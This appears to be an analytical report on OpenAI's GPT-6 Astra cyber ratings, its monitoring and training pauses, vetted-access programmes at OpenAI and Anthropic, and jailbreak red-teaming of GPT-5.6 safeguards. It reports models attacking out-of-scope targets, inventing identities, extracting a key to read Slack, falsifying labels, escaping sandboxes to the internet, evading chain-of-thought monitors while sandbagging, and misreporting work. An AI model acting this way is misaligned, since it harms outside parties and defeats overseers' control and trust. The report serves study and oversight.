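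Workloads that ran untrusted code needed stronger isolation before they could restart. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a break-in at one service could not by itself open a path to the internet. Training and evaluation with tools also needed monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

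OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone pauses the activity, which is a long time for an automated attack. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covered.

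OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Customers still had no access.

### 1 September: the evidence for Critical

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to declare Astra Critical. Some of that evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code, a short description and the patch, and earns credit for each step towards taking control of the program. The score combines the model's progress over five attempts.

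Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training cut-off. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence of skill because Astra could not have recalled the flaws from its training data.

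OpenAI ran this test with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access tier for approved defenders, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do. In a separate test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of an attack under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

Both sets mainly measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found. The Critical definition also requires a model to find flaws itself, so OpenAI's experts gave Astra two real targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

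Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the security measures in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the names of both products.

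These tests come closest to the Critical definition, but they cover only two products, while the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI ran the tests itself and has not published enough information for others to repeat them.

Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The system card does not specify which safeguards were active in these tests.

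Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or time limits, or defined "hardened" differently, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. Irregular's results confirm a large jump in ability, but the claim that Astra could defeat the best-defended systems rests on OpenAI's own assessment. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, although a reputation for building the most powerful model may help it attract customers.

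### Resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against harmful actions the model took on its own. For the first risk, it tested how often Astra refused jailbreak prompts asking for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The failures matter more to an attacker. Astra failed on 8.5% of the prompts, about one-fifth of Sol's 41.0%. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for Astra's failure rate is 5.6% to 11.6%.

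An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. For illustration, if ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI ran a second test with automated attackers that changed their approach in response to the model's answers, and it counted a success for the model only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

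The comparison with Sol favours Astra because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one style of attack.

OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers and other protections used in deployment. Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra with those protections in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found jailbreaks that produced help with building exploits, and the company added defences against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot see.

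### Whether Astra stayed within its authority

The second risk was that Astra would do something harmful without being asked, as other models had done in July. OpenAI's system card reports the company's own tests and those by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| What the model did | Tester | Version or setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
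|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | OpenAI | No system-level safeguards | 0% | 5% |
| Tried to get round an access restriction or similar warning | OpenAI | No system-level safeguards | 19% | 64% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | No cyber safeguards | 0% | 55.4% |
| Received a serious warning flag on an internal coding task | OpenAI | Codex, with simulated tools | 34 of 54,218 | 73 of 54,218 |
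| Attacked outside targets in a hacking exercise | UK AISI | Fully simulated; instructions did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 | No figure in the system card |
| Falsified data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | Near-final model; simulated task | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |

OpenAI designed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test the models had been attempting in July, and added an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. OpenAI cautioned that this result covers only two kinds of planted service and does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

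In the coding simulation, OpenAI replayed the start of real tasks from its staff and let each model continue. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but some of the flagged behaviour was worrying. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system.

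UK AISI's results are less reassuring, although they include no comparison with Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version on difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be accessible. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project or inventing identities to win its developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

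Clear instructions made a large difference, but even a 0.4% rate could mean many incidents if customers run a model millions of times. Astra also often considered the limits of its task before breaking them.

OpenAI's planted-target test had recorded no attacks by Astra. A company planning a release should be wary of a single overall claim that a model is "better aligned", because the result can change with the test.

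Astra often suspected that it was being tested, which makes both the reassuring and the alarming results weaker evidence. UK AISI could not tell how much this suspicion affected Astra's behaviour. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. With only three days to test, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

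### 3 September: launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI still released the model to selected organisations first, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Since the approval already covered a public launch, starting with a small group was an extra precaution rather than a condition of the approval.

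The released version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but blocked advanced work such as building exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers was due to get the blocked abilities first, followed by defenders with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

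OpenAI also used a monitor to detect unauthorised actions by the model during customers' use. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledged that it might miss harmful behaviour or intervene too late. Coverage also depends on the product. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot connect the steps of a task or stop the task automatically.

OpenAI knew at launch that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and disclosed this in its *Safety overview* (2026). In one test, researchers told Astra and Sol to underperform deliberately on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the models' chains of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's.

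Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better in several other tests, including one in which they caught every attack on a planted target. But they were little help in detecting deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably. Undetected underperformance would also undermine capability ratings, which depend on a model doing its best in tests. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had underperformed without instructions to do so. It launched Astra because the model's alignment tests had gone well, and said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify.

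### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no connection, and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI had restarted its large training run under the new security rules about three weeks earlier, so those rules had not blocked every route to the internet.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and paused their internal use for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's syndicated report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the incident to 2 September, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, which fits better with an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

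OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems and find other routes out. After the July breach, it had kept a few connections to services such as logging and identity checks, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This claim is narrower than saying no route remained, and it depends partly on the monitors, which Astra had already shown some ability to evade.

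OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection, and they practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

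The second pause did more than the first to remove the cause of the problem. In August, OpenAI had tried to make internet connections safer, but after September it removed live internet access from frontier training altogether. It presented this as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security, so it could lift the restriction when it thinks these have improved.

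### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The second fault makes the first more serious, because users cannot correct an unauthorised action if the model misleads them about it.

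OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model for complex professional and scientific work and lists token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was again rated Critical in cybersecurity, as was GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model for everyday work. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated High in AI self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached. InfoCity reported that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of these ratings.

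Those changes do not directly address the reason for shelving GPT-6.1. Monitoring can stop a model that exceeds its authority, and filters can block a malicious user, but neither makes the model more likely to respect limits or report its work honestly. Comparing the two versions on the same tests of both behaviours would provide better evidence, ideally with outsiders running some of the tests. A high score on professional tasks can't substitute for this, since a model may finish more tasks because it ignores restrictions.

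When InfoCity reported the launch, both models were already available through the API and to several groups of ChatGPT customers, including Plus and Enterprise subscribers. The first Critical model had started with selected organisations, but this launch was broader, so a Critical rating does not by itself lead OpenAI to begin with a small group. By November the company had two and a half months of experience with customers using a model at this level, which may have justified a faster release. However, GPT-6.2 Astra also had a High rating that its predecessor lacked.

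### Did the framework hold Astra back?

OpenAI wrote its safety framework well before it had a model close to the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required monitoring of training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, it extended this requirement to all use of Astra with tools, specifically because Astra might be Critical, a change that is especially hard to explain without the framework.

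OpenAI might also have made the same decisions without the framework. On 1 September, the company said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to strengthen its infrastructure. The breach therefore explains the most visible pause at least as well as Astra's rating does. The cause is less clear because OpenAI had told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while acknowledging that the incident had made them more urgent.

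OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post, which supports this more sceptical view. The framework would have restricted the company most if Astra had been officially Critical while its safeguards were still officially inadequate, and that never happened. OpenAI could reply that it had treated the model as Critical since 7 August, and that waiting for a formal rating before doing so would have been less safe.

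The framework probably changed how OpenAI handled Astra internally and delayed some of the work. It had less influence on the standard for release, because OpenAI developed the detailed safeguards during the delay and then judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Neither UK AISI's findings nor the decline in monitorability prevented the launch. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authority was enough to stop a release, although the 2025 framework sets no threshold for that behaviour.

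## Choosing and vetting the first users

A company that first releases a model to selected users, as OpenAI did with Astra, can invite them or take applications. In April 2026, Anthropic invited organisations whose software huge numbers of people depend on to join Project Glasswing, while OpenAI let defenders apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and admitted those it could verify. By November, the two companies' approaches had largely merged. Both verified a wide group of users for access to moderately risky abilities and picked a much smaller group for access to the most dangerous ones.

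### Project Glasswing: access by invitation

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing*, named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate programme. On Amazon's cloud platform, Mythos Preview was available in a single US region and only to organisations on an allow-list, which Amazon's account managers contacted directly (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

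Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests. Anthropic expected them to share lessons with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two security projects through the Linux Foundation.

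On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a clearer criterion than the April announcement had, which was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

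This criterion measures how much harm would follow if someone attacked the organisation. It is a weak guide to whether the organisation can keep a dangerous model secure, which is why the separate security requirements matter. It also favours large organisations by design. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so the enlarged group of about 200 was at most about one in a thousand of them.

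### Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verification

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) proposed considering who is making a request as well as what they ask for. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or from an attacker who has copied the code, so a filter based only on the request will either block both or help both. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only route. OpenAI still prohibited all users from stealing data, creating malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

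On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described identity checks like those banks use, which the company wanted to automate over time. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Because that model was more permissive, OpenAI made access to it a selective top tier of the open programme, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

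Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined. Eight were banks or investment firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners.

In May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the levels of access differed, using a flaw that was already public:

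- The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the attack, and offered safer help such as a tool to check for affected versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the demonstration for a test environment but refused to try it on a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live test as well.

OpenAI had trained the last model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. The difference in risk came almost entirely from its fewer refusals, so safety depended more on the checks on users. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models needed stronger account security, including phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems were phishing-resistant.

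### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security research, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often models completed advanced requests under each arrangement, such as chaining several flaws together or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Daybreak Red. OpenAI wrote the test, which measures how often a model responds rather than how well it does the work. Still, the gap is large enough to show that nearly all the loosening of restrictions on these requests came between Blue and Red.

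What a tier unlocks also depends on the model. OpenAI's Daybreak help page gave these terms on 30 November:

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
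| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue approval therefore has less effect on newer models. A defender who qualified in the summer could keep that status and find that it made no difference to the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also narrowed the options for individuals. In August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although some might hold Red as an exception.

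On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to its first Red customers and opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer, the broadcaster CNA reported. To use GPT-6 Cyber at the end of November, an organisation still needed separate approval, a verified security setup, and an approved list of internet addresses from which its software could connect.

OpenAI's safety framework lets the company count the trustworthiness of users as a safeguard, so The Next Web slightly overstated the case in August when it wrote that the framework governs capability but "does not govern who gets the keys". However, the framework sets no test for admission, which means OpenAI can change who qualifies by editing its programme terms.

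### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started its own verification programme in April, with a form for customers whose legitimate security work had triggered the filters on its public models. The original form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of a customer's exchanges. Including them would have meant loosening safeguards for users whose activity the company could not review afterwards.

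On 6 October, Anthropic merged this programme with Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

- Defense Access is for work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming that reported flaws are real. Organisations and individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, and up to 75 people in each can use it.
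- Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to attack high-risk systems in tests, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Each can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic requires more proof for higher tiers, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated by 2 December. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access must also show professional standing, for example through an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In-house teams must name their leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill.

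Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much each access tier unblocks. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access is therefore much safer to grant widely than Red Team Access, but a dishonest user with it could still complete some attacks.

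Early invitees kept an advantage after the method of selection changed. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used. A power company applying for the first time has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the work it could not do with Red Team Access.

Approval for the cybersecurity programme does not exempt users from Anthropic's biology safeguards, which stay on in every tier. Researchers whose work triggers them need a separate exemption. Anthropic's scaling policy allows trusted users to be exempt from the weapons classifiers, but security credentials are poor evidence that a person should have help with dangerous biology. A company staging the release of a model with both cybersecurity and biology capabilities needs separate checks for each.

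### The terms users accept

| Term | Project Glasswing, April–October | Daybreak, 30 November | Cyber Verification Program, 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an applicant must show | An attack on its code could be catastrophic; members added in June also had to meet security requirements | Identity, security ability and planned defensive work; individuals also need a hardware security key | Identity and security work; for higher tiers, professional evidence and stronger account controls |
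| What the company monitors | Classifiers watch for abuse without blocking it | OpenAI monitors use; approval does not include zero data retention | Anthropic retains data and staff review automated flags, with exceptions for some customers |
| What users may not do | Use the model for anything but defence | Test systems without permission, resell access or build it into products for customers | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or serving customers without separate approval |
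| How access ends | The April and June announcements set out no procedure | The help page sets out no procedure | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies |

Some of these controls work automatically. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and users have to switch it on for each request that needs it. This keeps the looser safeguards out of routine work, though someone who has taken over an approved account could presumably switch Daybreak on too.

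The rules on records have become more flexible. An organisation that already has a data retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it within the verification programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the records in cloud systems they control. This would help banks and governments that cannot leave sensitive security data with a supplier, but the records' value as a safeguard depends on Anthropic still being able to investigate suspicious activity.

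Revocation is the least developed part of all three programmes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but neither its help page nor OpenAI's describes an independent appeal. A developer planning a preview should decide in advance who can suspend a user, how quickly, and what happens to the exploits that user has already produced.

### A small group or a large one

A small group is easier to watch, and each new account is one more that somebody might steal or misuse. Suppose this happens to one approved account in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that it happens at least once is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. A company that admits thousands of people should therefore assume that some accounts will be stolen or misused, and limit what any one of them can do. This is the main argument for giving a large group fewer abilities than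 a small one.

Glasswing showed that a short list of partners does not guarantee control over who gets access. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, wrote that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' systems. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity affected its own systems, and noted in its headline that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

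Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. If so, two weeks of monitoring had not ended the group's access. The monitors may have had little to notice, since they look for abuse and the group was apparently avoiding security work. The weak point was a supplier, so vetting the partners, however thoroughly, would not have fixed it. Counting organisations also understates how many people can reach a model, because the developer and each partner have employees and contractors.

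Being too selective also leaves organisations outside the group to defend themselves with weaker tools, while attackers may get a comparable model from another developer. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by letting outsiders receive results from Mythos without using it directly. Since August, its code-scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos 5 for business customers, and security companies have been building the model into their own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is much lower if users can receive a patch or an alert but cannot tell the model to write an exploit. That seems right, although a detailed report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker, so such a product still needs checks to ensure that customers scan only their own code.

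### Objections to the companies choosing

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with early access to the best model may find flaws or build products that its rivals cannot match. Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave access first to mostly large American firms.

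OpenAI replied by criticising selection itself. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI said it wanted objective criteria instead of manual decisions. This is a fair defence of Daybreak Blue, which individuals can join, but it works less well for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave first to customers it had selected from an already restricted tier.

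Anthropic's June expansion partly answered the complaint about American firms, and the company said later expansions would also include organisations overseas. But its later rules give foreign applicants other concerns. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real security concerns, since a government might force a company to share a tool that the government could use to attack other countries. But an honest hospital in such a country cannot change the law it operates under, and Anthropic publishes no list that would show how that law affects the hospital's application.

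Volunteers maintain some of the code that large companies rely on, and few have a security team or the time to apply for special programmes. Both companies have responded with money and services. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to cyber defence in February, and in April said its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic followed its $4 million in donations with a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October it launched a free scanning service for open-source projects and acknowledged that their maintainers are severely short of resources (Anthropic, 2026).

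Individual maintainers can now get Defense Access too, with a target of two days for a decision, but they need a paid account. Credits pay for model use, but a volunteer who receives a long list of possible flaws still has to find time to check and fix them.

One objection is that restricted access lets a company sell a dangerous model while taking credit for caution. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public at the time. Glasswing's credits paid for Anthropic's own service, so they probably cost the company less than their face value, and they introduced large customers to a product with a published price. But Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, and OpenAI states that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee Daybreak access. Commercial and safety motives can both be genuine here, which is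 a reason to judge the selection by its published criteria and results.

Anthropic's solution for excluded defenders may make the competition problem worse. If a small utility can get Mythos only through a security company's product, that company gains a customer because Anthropic approved the company. The advantage need not stay with the first partners. Since October, any organisation in the verification programme has been able to apply to run security services for clients, and Anthropic later opened applications for tightly limited products. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. In December, Anthropic was still making the decisions itself, with the US government involved in the top tier.

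### Three invented applicants

The following cases apply Anthropic's December rules and include OpenAI's nearest equivalent where it helps. Both companies reserve the right to refuse someone who appears to qualify.

Ana lives in Brazil and is the only maintainer of a popular image library. She wants to check whether the flaws people report to her are real. She applies as an individual with a paid account and submits her passport, a description of her work and links to fixes she has published. Anthropic gives her Defense Access, which covers only her. At OpenAI she could get Daybreak Blue if she used a hardware security key, but that access would not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. She cannot apply for a higher tier at either company, however good her record.

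A six-person firm tests clients' defences under contract and applies for Red Team Access. It has two certified testers, a public website and a recent client reference, and its security controls meet the standard. But it registered as a business eight months ago, and Anthropic requires at least a year from small firms that have no accreditation or similar proof. For now, the firm gets Defense Access, which does not cover its main work. It can reapply when it is a year old, or sooner if it earns a CVE credit in its own name. Either way, it needs separate approval to use the model for client work, and its own staff must run the model and give clients only the finished results.

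An electricity company with nine in-house testers applies for Specialized Access because it runs critical infrastructure. It provides its entry in the industry's registry, proof of its security obligations, the name of the testing team's leader, the testers' certificates and confirmation that a responsible manager approves every test. Its staff use company-managed devices and phishing-resistant logins, and have passed background checks. But the company plans to test only its office network and billing system, which Red Team Access already allows, so Anthropic gives the nine testers Red Team Access and the rest of the security staff Defense Access. If the company later wants to test attacks on the equipment that controls the grid, it must show which tests Red Team Access blocks, and Anthropic will review the request with the US government.

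## Testing safeguards during a limited preview

A limited preview can help a company learn what its model can do, whether the safeguards stop misuse, and whether legitimate users can still get their work done. Testers measure the model's abilities with the safeguards off, but they have to turn the safeguards on and attack them to find out whether they hold. To learn whether legitimate users can work, the company needs such users to send their usual requests.

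OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 ran from 26 June to 9 July 2026. It is a useful case because OpenAI published one system card, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when about 20 organisations got access and another, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when the public did.

Before the preview began, OpenAI had largely determined how capable its models were. In its most open-ended test, the flagship model, Sol, spent days searching browsers and other well-defended programs for flaws. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of attacks but never a complete one, so OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, not Critical. The US government had asked for the preview, but OpenAI also used it to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could "complete normal work reliably and efficiently". The company warned participants to expect delays and some wrongly blocked requests.

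### The layers under test

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks, even when a user disguises the purpose. For Sol and the cheaper Terra, it added activation classifiers, which monitor activity inside the network as the model writes. If the activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output to the user until a separate check has assessed the content.

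Every conversation also goes through a two-step scan. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower language model, called the "safety reasoner", then compares them with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the high-risk answers. OpenAI looks more closely at accounts that are flagged repeatedly and may restrict, suspend or ban them.

OpenAI measured the scan's recall, the share of risky items it catches. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity examples, recall was 81.6% at the start of the preview, so the scan missed nearly one in five. OpenAI is less worried about single misses than this figure might suggest, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the scan missed a fifth of harmful exchanges and each miss were independent of the others, an attack that needed ten such exchanges would go undetected about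 once in ten million attempts.

A universal jailbreak removes that protection because an attacker can use the same trick at every step. The scan's misses are no longer independent, so an attacker who gets past it once can keep getting past it. OpenAI therefore focused its testing more on universal jailbreaks than on tricks that work for a single request.

### Attacks by machines and by people

OpenAI's automated red-teaming used computing power equivalent to running one A100 GPU, a widely used AI chip, for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The company used several search methods, including reinforcement learning, to find inputs that would defeat the safeguards across many requests.

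OpenAI tested how much the best of these jailbreaks would help an attacker by running it on CyberGym, a public test in which a model reproduces known flaws in real software. Sol normally solved 83.6% of the tasks. With the jailbreak and the blocking off, it solved 83.0%, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the blocking on, the attacker initially solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero.

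The zero shows that the repair worked on one attack OpenAI already knew about, but not how many other attacks the search failed to find. Both system cards give the same figures, so OpenAI had finished this experiment before the preview started.

Human testers worked alongside the automated search. According to OpenAI, four private red-teaming groups got access on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and tested for over a month. Their connection behaved like the real product but also showed them the safety reasoner's reasoning and what the classifiers flagged. An attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks such as CyberGym. The company mitigated all the groups' findings before the public launch. It did not name the groups or say how many jailbreaks they found.

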